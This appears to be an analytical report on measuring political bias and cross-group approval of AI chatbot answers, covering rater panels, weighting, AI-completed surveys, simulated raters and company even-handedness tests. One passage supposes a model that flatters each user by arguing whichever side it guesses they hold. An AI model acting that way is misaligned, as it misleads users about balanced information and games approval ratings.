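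If the researchers can tell the two waves apart, they could use the change in pay as a partial check by comparing conservatives who took part for $2.25 with those who took part only after the increase. If the second, more reluctant group approved less of the AI answers, conservatives who never took part might approve even less. Similar approval in both waves would be mildly reassuring, but everyone in both waves had chosen to join Prolific.

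Poole-Dayan and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, but matched their participants to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Matching should keep the sample from being too young or too female, but it doesn't make the older people on Prolific typical of older people in general.

### What weighting can repair

Researchers can weight ratings as pollsters weight survey answers. In this invented example, conservatives under 50 are overrepresented among the raters, and the older conservatives who rate answers are more favorable to AI than older conservatives in general.

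| Conservatives | Share of all conservatives | Share of conservative raters | Approval among raters | Approval among everyone in the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50 and over | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The raters' plain average is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65. Weighting the two age groups equally gives 0.60, but the true figure for all conservatives is 0.55. The weights correct the age groups' shares and remove half of the error. The other half remains because counting each older rater more heavily doesn't change what that person thinks. In general:

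error after weighting = sum over groups of population share × (approval among raters − approval among everyone in the group)

Weighting can even make a result less accurate. If older conservatives outside the panel liked the answer more than those in it, and true approval among all older conservatives was 0.58, approval among conservatives of all ages would be 0.64. The unweighted estimate of 0.65 would then be closer to the true figure than the weighted 0.60. Researchers can't tell from the panel alone whether this has happened. To find out, they would need ratings of some of the same answers from a probability sample that includes people who are rarely online.

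Stray and colleagues report average ratings for each side and a regression that controls for characteristics such as gender and employment. The regression can adjust for characteristics the researchers recorded, but not for whatever makes people join Prolific.

### When the hardest group to recruit sets the score

In PARETO, conservatives were the hardest to recruit and also gave the lower average rating to all five models' default responses. Minimum approval is especially sensitive to errors in measuring such a group.

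Claude's default responses, for example, received 0.64 from conservatives and 0.70 from liberals. Suppose conservatives in general would have given them 0.54. Correcting this error of 0.10 would lower the equal-weight mean by 0.05, from 0.67 to 0.62, but would lower the minimum by the full 0.10, from 0.64 to 0.54. If conservatives in general would instead have given 0.74, the minimum would rise only to 0.70, because liberals would then be the less satisfied side. The effect on a pooled mean would depend on what share of the raters were conservative.

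An error that affects every answer equally distorts a ranking less. Subtracting 0.10 from all of PARETO's conservative averages still leaves the balanced answers with the highest minimum, 0.58, followed by Claude's default responses at 0.54. But it widens the gap between the two sides' ratings of the balanced answers from 0.01 to 0.11, almost as large as the original gap for GPT's default responses. The finding that balanced answers please both sides equally therefore depends more on whether the conservative raters are typical than does the finding that balanced answers do better than the alternatives.

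An error that affects some answers more than others could also change the ranking. Conservative raters in PARETO scored the balanced answers only 0.04 higher than Claude's default responses. If conservatives outside the panel dislike hearing the other side's arguments more than those on it do, that advantage could disappear.

### AI-written answers in online panels

Researchers who hire people online also need to know that people are doing the work. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations that others have treated as one. A person may use a chatbot to help write an answer, or hand the whole survey to an AI agent, a program that can operate a website. Agents might also have their own panel accounts and take surveys without any human involvement, which is much harder to arrange.

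Help from chatbots is the most common of the three, but estimates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. Under 10 percent of participants on Prolific appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer, compared with over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers found no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use it, but with a group that small, the true rate could still have been about 6 percent.

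*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) gives a much higher figure for Prolific. In a pilot study without protection against bots, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy and paste for other reasons. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73 percent of respondents on Prolific said they did not use AI in their work there, and the rest said they used it for minor improvements to their language. People may be reluctant to admit more to a company that pays them.

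Evidence of agents taking entire surveys is scarcer. Sean Westwood, whose team measured the perceived slant of AI answers, showed in 2025 that an agent could get past the usual quality checks. Andrew Gordon of Prolific then led a study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, that looked for agents among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent elsewhere. Most of these resembled older scripted bots. Differences between platforms in how carefully people answered were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help.

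Prolific paid for that study and built its detection tool. In a pilot, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific has not released it. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who has not released the code for the 2025 agent. Two of those five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific. The low figures are plausible, but independent researchers still need to confirm them.

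They may also not last. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors easily spotted simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several clues from the agents' behavior worked considerably better than the best existing detector. Surveys without a controlled panel are much more exposed to bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that bots wrote 76 percent of the responses to a British government consultation on smoking.

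PARETO required a comment of at least 60 characters on each answer, which might have tempted people to use a chatbot. The ratings took only a click, so people who used AI for the comments may still have rated honestly. Stray and colleagues used Prolific's checks for bots and AI, looked for duplicate and irrelevant comments, and removed 51 participants, or 0.7 percent. A poor result on Prolific's checks counted only against participants who had also submitted duplicate comments, so some people who used AI probably remained.

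A few false respondents would have little effect if they were spread evenly. If 5 percent of the ratings came from programs that rated everything 0.75, the differences between answers would shrink by 5 percent. False respondents are more of a danger if they are concentrated in a scarce group that researchers pay extra to reach. In a talk about its 2021 samples, the Pew Research Center warned that sizeable shares of the people counted in some subgroups might not belong there. PARETO had some protection because it relied on political labels that people had given before they saw the study.

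When people misstate their own position, carelessly or deliberately, an AI answer looks more balanced than it is. If 10 percent of the people on each side belong on the other, a true approval gap of 0.30 appears as 0.24. Chatbots posing as partisans could make the gap look larger, since *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that AI-generated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

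### Model rankings by age, politics and country

Even honest, careful raters disagree about which models are best. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, held the same conversation with two unnamed models and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers all work for Prolific, where they recruited the participants. They weighted the overall results to match census data.

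They then compared each model's overall rank with its rank in particular groups. The average difference was 2.8 places between age groups, 1.5 between political groups and 1.3 between ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first in the older groups in both countries.

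Some of this movement is probably noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only about 130 to 190 per model. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a small change in votes could move one of them several places. Noise is less likely to explain the larger shifts between age groups, although older and younger people may also have discussed different subjects.

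Participants chose their own topics, so the small effect of party is weak evidence about how Democrats and Republicans would rate answers on abortion. Party might have mattered more if everyone had discussed politics. The effect of age, however, is a concern for PARETO, because its sample underrepresented older people. If older people also react differently to political answers, a sample with the right political balance could still produce the wrong ranking.

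Analyses of smaller groups have few votes for each comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reused these data for 15 models, with 3,740 votes from Democrats and 2,998 from Republicans. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so there were only about 29 Republican votes per pair on average. The same paper reports that groups of voters on LMArena, a public website where people choose between two models' answers, often differ about which model in a pair is better. LMArena's overall ranking therefore depends on who chooses to use the site.

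Two other datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, record how different populations judge AI answers, but neither allows a test like PARETO's. Stray and colleagues explain that PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so opposing groups did not rate the same answers. PRISM also doesn't record participants' positions on the issues, and Community Alignment contains no political prompts.

### Who rates Community Notes

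Community Notes doesn't pay its raters or set quotas, and a small minority of them cast most of the ratings. In the data that *Two Fault Lines* analyzed, the busiest 1 percent of raters cast 23.1 percent of the ratings, and the busiest 10 percent cast 61.5 percent. The top 1 percent averaged about 4,600 ratings each, and the bottom 90 percent averaged about 85. The data exclude people with fewer than ten ratings, so the full pool is probably even more uneven.

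Each rater counts once on any given note, but busy raters rate many more notes. The software fits the line of disagreement to all the ratings together, so busy raters also have more influence on where it places that line. If their views differ from other users' views, the line may describe disagreements among busy raters better than those among the public. *Two Fault Lines* raises this possibility but doesn't test whether the busiest raters are unusual.

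Note writers also influence the results. On the left-right axis, 71.2 percent of notes fell on their author's side, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If one side supplies most of the authors, raters will mostly see notes that lean that way.

Some languages have too few raters for the system to work well. Only 1,921 notes, fewer than one in a thousand, were in Greek script, and they received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. To separate the effect of few ratings from other causes, the researchers weighted the notes as in a survey. They sorted each language's notes into categories by number of ratings, calculated the share that X had published in each category, and weighted the categories to match their proportions among all notes.

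| Notes | Share published | Share published after adjusting for number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Arabic | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |

After the adjustment, the Greek figure was no longer below the overall rate, which fell within its range of uncertainty. Of the ten languages studied, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate. A language with few notes doesn't always have a low publication rate. There were only 916 Korean notes, but X published an above-average share of them even before the adjustment.

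The adjusted figures are rough. Publishing a note brings it more ratings, so the number of ratings is partly a result of the outcome the researchers are trying to explain. They also identified languages by script and accented letters, which works well for Greek but confuses Portuguese with French and Spanish.

*Two Fault Lines* recommends recruiting more raters in languages that lack them, and suggests that machine translation could let more people judge each note. It advises against lowering the publication threshold for small languages, because a coordinated group can most easily take over a small pool of raters.

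## Simulated raters and automated judges

Paying PARETO's 7,434 participants cost at least $16,700, and the results cover one version of each of five models. A developer who wants to compare ten drafts of a new model, or score thousands of answers during training, can't hire that many people every time. A language model can produce as many ratings within hours for much less money, so researchers and AI companies have begun to use models instead.

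Researchers and AI companies use models in place of human raters in three ways. Some have a model predict how a population would answer a survey question. Others have it predict how a particular person would rate a particular answer. AI companies also have models grade answers against written rules about political balance, without predicting how any particular person would react. Only the second method, predicting individual ratings, can produce a cross-group approval score.

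### Predicting how a population answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on real survey results. Their dataset, SubPOP, includes 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, none of them from the polls behind OpinionQA. Each training example names a group, such as people who live in the South, and gives the share of that group who chose each answer to a question. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, averaged over groups and questions:

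loss = sum over options of people's share × log(people's share ÷ model's probability)

If 20 percent of a group chose an option and the model assigns it a probability of 1 percent, that option adds 0.2 × log(20) = 0.60 to the loss. The loss therefore rises sharply when a model assigns a very low probability to an answer that many people give, as tuned chatbots often do.

The team tested the trained models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for 22 groups. Lower distances are better.

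| Source of the prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which group to imitate | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A new sample drawn from the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before training, Llama had covered 27 percent of the distance from a uniform guess to the sample of real people. Training raised that to 57 percent on OpinionQA and 64 percent on the General Social Survey, so the model had not just learned the style of Pew's questions. Suh and colleagues report that training left a gap between predictions and real answers 32 to 46 percent smaller than the best alternative methods did. They suggest using such models to try out a survey before running it, not to replace respondents. Stronger models may need this training less, since Claude Opus 5 predicted European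 survey results about as well as a model trained for the task.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no survey answers. For each question and country, a model chooses relevant traits, always age and gender, and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. Software then lists every combination of these traits and estimates how common each combination is by multiplying the published population shares of its traits. If half of adults are women and 30 percent of adults have a degree, the software estimates that 15 percent are women with degrees, even if women in that country are more likely than men to have one.

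A model then discards implausible combinations and writes a persona for each remaining group, along with several views that such people might hold. It predicts an answer distribution from each view, and the software averages the distributions within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested this with four open models on 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions covering 131 countries. The average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.27 to 0.29, which is 13 to 25 percent lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on the writing of different communities. On a subset about health and the environment, the reductions were 8 to 26 percent. In a separate test, they compared their method with training directly on GlobalOpinionQA answers. Training did better with one model (0.217 against 0.292) but worse with the other three, including a distance of 0.539 with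 one.

Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. This suggests that the group predictions were flawed, because a country's opinion distribution is by definition the average of its groups' distributions, weighted by size, so correct predictions and weights would give the exact answer. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain the result. A method can therefore predict a country's overall distribution fairly well while getting its groups wrong, which would make it unreliable for a cross-group score.

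Neither study measures what a model writes when someone asks for its view of gun control. Grief-Albert's team found that tuning can improve a model's predictions while making its own answers less like the public's, so good predictions are not evidence that a chatbot's default responses follow public opinion.

They are also weak evidence about approval. Knowing that most conservatives oppose a policy doesn't show how they would rate a text that presents both sides. In PARETO, conservatives rated such texts 0.68 on average, only a little lower than texts arguing their own side.

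### Predicting how a person rates an answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to predict ratings directly. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, scores a model by the share of viewpoint groups whose members feel, on average, that its answer represents them. Participants had rated eight models' answers on a five-point scale. The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted each rating from the participant's written view and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. The researchers ran each prediction three times and averaged the results. They predicted ratings only for the benchmark's 15 questions from Westwood's slant study.

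The judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points. Predicting each rating from the average of the person's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so most of the judge's accuracy could have come from information about how generously each person rates. The judge makes it cheaper to score a new model on an old question, but for a new question, researchers still need new participants to write down their views and rate some answers.

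The researchers tested whether the judge could score a model it had no human ratings for. For each of the eight models in turn, they replaced that model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and recalculated all the scores. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the ranking based only on human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

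This result is less impressive than it sounds because seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still based on human ratings. A judge that placed the remaining model at random each time would have produced an average correlation of 0.84, and one that always placed it fourth would have produced 0.91.

A harder test is to rank all eight models by the judge's scores alone. The published judge scores have a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ones, mainly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. This doesn't prove that the judge is poor, because most of the models' human scores were too close together to rank reliably. But the 0.88 is weak evidence of how well the judge can rank new models.

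Even if a judge had scored all eight models, that would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.88 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to nearly 1.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also checked whether the judge was less accurate for some groups than for others. The size of its errors did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. It did differ by political party, but party explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation. This is only partly reassuring, because the test ignored whether predictions were too high or too low. If the judge's predictions were 0.05 too high for every liberal and 0.05 too low for every conservative, the errors would be the same size for both groups, but an answer that both liked equally would appear to have a gap of 0.10.

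The researchers recommend using the judge to narrow down candidate models before a full human study. Even then, an error like the one for Claude could put the wrong model into that study.

### One model playing several groups

A cheaper method replaces real participants with a model. A researcher tells the model to answer as a conservative, then as a liberal, and has each persona rate the same text. However, the personas may be caricatures of real conservatives and liberals.

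Lutz and colleagues also had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. Descriptions of nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people were generally less varied and contained more words that set them apart from descriptions of white people or men. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other racial groups.

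Stereotyping decreased when the researchers presented the persona's traits as interview answers, or implied them with a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of stating them. These formats also brought the models' survey answers closer to people's. Two teams that simulate the same groups with different prompts could therefore reach different conclusions about how far apart those groups are.

This experiment covered race and gender, so it is only indirect evidence about political personas. The exaggerated group differences that Grief-Albert's team and Smith found are more direct evidence, and they suggest that caricature is the more likely error with tuned chatbots. However, both studies measured survey answers, not ratings of AI-written text.

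If simulated ratings are exaggerated in the same way, the ranking of models could change. In PARETO, conservatives rated both GPT's and Grok's default responses 0.60, while liberals rated GPT's 0.72 and Grok's 0.61. Suppose a simulation gets the average of the two sides right but doubles the gap between them. GPT's ratings would become 0.54 and 0.78, while Grok's would barely change. Grok would then have clearly higher minimum approval, although real conservatives rated the two equally.

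Personas within a group also tend to be too similar, as in Jang's Korean study. Adding more personas then does little to improve accuracy, because they share the model's errors. If c is the correlation between the errors of any two of n simulated raters:

effective number of raters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If the correlation between simulated raters is 0.2, the average rating from 100 or even 1,000 of them is only about as precise as the average from five independent raters. A researcher who treats 1,000 simulated raters as independent will report a margin of error that is far too small.

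### Company tests of even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI use models as graders, not as stand-ins for members of the public. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing sides. For example, one asks for an essay defending Democratic health policies, and the other asks for an essay defending Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two answers. For the main score, even-handedness, it checks whether they are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

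Even-handedness scores in November 2025 were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude ran with its public system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The score improved mainly on requests for humorous political stories and for persuasive arguments. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Anthropic updates the evaluation periodically, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025.

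OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
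- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged prompts, especially liberal ones. PARETO also found lower approval for answers to charged prompts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, mentions the evaluation but gives no newer scores.

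OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 1,000 were about politics (an invented figure), the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 10 percent of the political responses.

Neither company's score includes approval from opposed groups. Anthropic's compares two answers to different requests, not two groups' reactions to one answer. A model that wrote equally strong propaganda for whichever side asked could do well on even-handedness, although PARETO's raters gave low approval to answers that argued for the other side. Grok 4 came second on Anthropic's test, but Grok 4.1's default responses had the lowest average minimum approval of the five models in PARETO. This hints that the results can differ in practice, though the model versions and tasks were also different.

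Anthropic tested its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by comparing it with other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs. Some agreement is expected by chance because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed a random 90 percent of pairs would agree 82 percent of the time. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was neutral but never did what the user asked, or one side got a more persuasive answer.

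Human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar test. Anthropic correctly treats the models' higher agreement as a sign of consistency. But some of the human disagreement may be what a cross-group score is meant to detect. If conservatives and liberals disagree about whether two essays are equally strong, a grader that always gives the same verdict hides that disagreement.

These tests are still useful for finding specific faults, such as a model writing three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. They can also cover many more prompts than a human study. They measure how well a model follows its developer's idea of balance, but finding out whether people on both sides share that idea requires human raters.

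### Validating a simulated approval score

Before developers rely on simulated approval, they need to compare it with ratings by real people from each group. The people, the issues and the models that wrote the answers should all be new to the simulator. Researchers could run part of this test with PARETO's data by hiding every rating for five of the 20 issues, or for one type of answer, and checking whether the simulator reproduces the hidden ratings.

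Researchers should check a simulator's errors separately for each side, including whether its predictions are too high or too low, because a simulator can be accurate overall and still produce a false gap between the sides. The errors must also be small compared with the differences that matter. In PARETO, the gap between the two sides was 0.06 for Claude's default responses and 0.12 for GPT's. A simulator whose estimates of the gap are often off by 0.05 couldn't reliably distinguish the two models' gaps.

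The simulator should also do clearly better than simple guesses, such as predicting the group's average rating for every answer. To set an upper target, researchers can split the real raters in half and measure how well one half's results predict the other's. No simulator needs to be more accurate than that, and without this figure it is hard to tell a poor simulator from noisy human data. To show that a simulator can rank models, researchers should use it to score every model, and they will need many more than eight models.

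Developers don't have to choose between people and simulation. They can simulate ratings for a large set of answers, have people rate a random sample of those answers, and correct each group's average:

corrected approval = average simulated rating of all answers + average of (real rating − simulated rating) in the sample

Suppose simulated conservatives give 1,000 answers an average rating of 0.62. For 100 of these answers, picked at random, the simulated average is 0.63 and the real conservatives' average is 0.57. The corrected average for all 1,000 is 0.62 + (0.57 − 0.63) = 0.56. Random selection matters because the simulator may be more accurate on some kinds of answers than on others.

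The better simulated ratings predict real ones, the fewer human ratings this method needs. If their correlation is r and the simulated set is very large, it needs about 1 − r² times as many human ratings as a study without simulation. OvertonBench's judge had a rank correlation of 0.66 with individual ratings. If the ordinary correlation is similar, developers would need about 56 percent as many human ratings. Predicting each rating from the person's average rating of the other answers gave a rank correlation of 0.64, which would give 59 percent under the same assumption, so a simple average would reduce the number of human ratings almost as much as the judge.

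A simulator's validation can also stop holding once developers use its scores to select or train models, because selection favors whatever the simulator overrates. A developer who used OvertonBench's judge to pick the best of the benchmark's eight models would have chosen Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which real participants ranked seventh. Training a model on simulated approval repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times, so the trained model needs new ratings from people on both sides.

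## When the two kinds of score rank models in opposite orders

A developer who chooses the model with the highest approval may pass over the one that best matches public opinion. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed both an opinion-matching score and a cross-group approval score for the same models, so nobody knows how often the two rank models in opposite orders. PARETO's ratings are enough to construct an example, and a few studies have compared measures that resemble one score or the other.

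### A constructed reversal

On a hypothetical issue, 60 percent of the public takes the liberal side and 40 percent takes the conservative side. Model P's written answers support the liberal side 60 percent of the time and the conservative side the rest of the time, and it picks between two poll options in the same proportions. Model Q always writes a balanced answer, but when it has to pick one of the two poll options, it always picks the liberal one.

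The models and the 60/40 split are invented, but the approval figures are averages from real ratings. Stray and colleagues found that liberals rated liberal answers 0.75, conservative answers 0.48 and balanced answers 0.69. Conservatives rated them 0.47, 0.74 and 0.68. P's average approval is therefore:

liberals: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.64

conservatives: 0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.58

P matches the public perfectly and scores 1.0 on OpinionQA's formula. Q picks the liberal option 40 percentage points more often than the public does and scores 0.60. But both sides give Q more approval than P, so every approval formula described earlier ranks Q first.

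No mixture of P's one-sided answers would reach Q's 0.68. P's score from its less satisfied side is highest when about 48 percent of its answers make the liberal case, and both sides then give it 0.61.

Q's poor match depends entirely on how it behaves when it has to choose. If it split its choices evenly, its match would rise to 0.90, but its users would still read the same balanced answers. If Q always picked option A, averaging over both answer orders would also raise its match to 0.90.

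The approval figures also depend on a choice, namely the order of averaging. P's 0.58 comes from averaging each side's approval over all of P's answers and then taking the lower average. One can instead take the lower approval of each answer and then average:

0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.47

The difference arises because different answers from P offend different sides, and averaging over the answers first lets each side's high scores offset its low ones. Averaging also shrinks the gap between the sides, from about 0.27 on a typical answer to 0.06 overall. Someone who asks P a question reads only one answer, so 0.47 better describes how a reader on the opposing side would react. Stray and colleagues averaged over the ten prompts on each issue before taking that issue's minimum, so a model that switched sides from prompt to prompt would score closer to 0.58.

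A model that flattered its users could get even better average scores. Suppose it guessed each user's side correctly and argued for that side. Then 60 percent of its answers would be liberal, a perfect match, and liberals would rate the answers they received 0.75 on average, and conservatives 0.74. But the other side would rate each answer below 0.50. PARETO's random assignment would reveal this, but a company that only asked users to rate their own conversations would miss it.

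The example applies averages over 20 issues to a single issue. The numbers for a real issue would differ, and Q's advantage would probably be smaller where people strongly prefer answers that take their side, as conservatives did on abortion.

### When both scores prefer the same model

The reversal happens only if a model takes sides in roughly the public's proportions. Tuned models in the studies described earlier rarely did that, and tended instead to pick one option nearly every time. R, a less extreme model of this one-sided kind, argues for the liberal side 75 percent of the time and picks the liberal poll option equally often.

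| Invented model | Match with the public | Liberals' approval | Conservatives' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: takes the liberal side 60 percent of the time | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Q: balanced answers, always picks the liberal option | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Q: balanced answers, splits its choices evenly | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| R: takes the liberal side 75 percent of the time | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

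If Q splits its choices evenly, it scores higher than R on matching and on approval from both sides. If 99 percent of R's choices were liberal, its match would fall to 0.61 and its conservative approval to 0.47. A developer whose model behaves like R could therefore improve both scores by teaching it to present both sides, provided the model also became less certain when forced to choose.

Related measures have also agreed on real text. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared models' reviews of 100 books with human reviews. It measured how many of the points that people raised also appeared in the models' reviews, and whether they appeared about as often. Gemini 2.5 did best on both measures when it wrote each review as a different persona. Both measures describe a whole collection of reviews, which makes agreement more likely than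 when one score applies to single answers. The study didn't measure approval from opposing groups.

### Why the scores disagree

Opinion matching usually depends on the options a model picks, and cross-group approval depends on what it writes, so a developer can change one score without changing the other. GPT-5.4 wrote the liberal, conservative and balanced answers in PARETO, so P and Q could be the same model with different instructions. If a researcher then gave that model poll questions without those instructions, P and Q would get the same opinion-matching score.

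Scoring the written answers for opinion match wouldn't fully solve this, because a balanced answer fits neither option. If a researcher counted each balanced answer as half a vote for each side, Q would score 0.90, but leaving those answers out would leave nothing to score. Opinion matching has a similar problem, since Liu and colleagues found that option probabilities and stated percentages often describe different opinions.

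The scores also conflict because matching weights the liberal and conservative answers by the size of each side, while minimum approval ignores size. The conflict therefore grows as the public becomes more lopsided. If the public split 90 to 10 and each group's approval of each answer stayed the same, P would need to give the liberal answer 90 percent of the time to keep its perfect match, and its conservative approval would fall to 0.50. Q, which splits its answers evenly, would keep its approval score of 0.68, but its match would fall to 0.60. If the public split 50 to 50, Q would match perfectly and the scores would not conflict.

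Changing how groups are weighted can change a ranking even when every rating stays the same. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate this with a question about strict limits on carbon emissions. Of the 60 people who answered, 49 wanted strict rules, 3 wanted regulation balanced against economic cost, and 8 opposed regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the group of 49, and Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only the group of 3. If each group counts equally, both models score 0.33. If groups are weighted by size, o4-mini scores 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.05.

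On the benchmark's 15 political questions, DeepSeek R1 ranked second of eight models with equal group weights and seventh with weights by group size. The two rankings correlate at only 0.43, although they use the same answers and ratings. Most models scored too close together to rank reliably, so the exact correlation means little, but the example shows that population weights can matter even without a poll question.

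Wu and Bodhwani argue that different purposes call for different weights. A model that estimates public opinion should preserve the real proportions, a tool for public deliberation may give more space to neglected arguments, and a policy concerned with fairness may put the worst-served group first. They write that these systems "need not share a single optimum". On that view, P and Q suit different purposes, and the reversal is a reason to decide what the model is for.

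The scores also differ in whether they measure many answers together or a single answer. P represents the public only across many conversations, while each of Q's answers contains both sides. Ordinary tuning seems to move models from P's pattern toward Q's. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 controversial yes/no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and collected five replies to each question from each version. GPT-4 sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly gave one side, while most of the chat model's replies gave both. The chat model's five replies to a question were also more alike than the base model's.

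This suggests that real reversals are most likely between a base model and its tuned version. The base model may match the public better because its answers vary, while the tuned version may please both sides more because each answer covers more views. But such a reversal would be easy to produce and not very informative. GPT-4 rated the base model's replies 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chat model's 4.78, so people on both sides might prefer the chat model for reasons unrelated to politics. Comparing finished chatbots would be more useful.

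Finally, measurement error alone can produce reversals. Suppose one model is truly better on both scores, by one standard error of the measured difference. Each score then has about a 16 percent chance of putting the models in the wrong order. If the errors are independent, the two scores will disagree about 27 percent of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). Reversals between closely matched models are therefore weak evidence that the scores conflict.

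### OvertonBench and perceived slant

The closest thing to a direct comparison of two scores on the same models is between OvertonBench and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's earlier study of perceived political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took 15 of OvertonBench's 60 questions from the slant study and the other 45, on values, family, work and other subjects, from PRISM. Participants gave 28,992 ratings of how well eight models' answers represented their own perspectives.

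An answer covers a viewpoint if the cluster of participants who hold it rates the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. A model's score is:

OvertonScore = average over questions of (viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found)

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3), and only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to 0.69, so almost a third of the viewpoints had no answer that represented them well.

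The researchers then compared coverage with perceived slant for seven models on the 15 shared questions. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be seen as more slanted toward Democrats. The correlation between coverage and the slant score was −0.41, with lower slant scores meaning a slant toward Democrats. For example, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions and was the second most slanted model on the slant study's leaderboard. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a potential trade-off, because a bland centrist answer may seem neutral but leave many people unrepresented, while an answer that includes several views may seem more biased when raters compare it with another.

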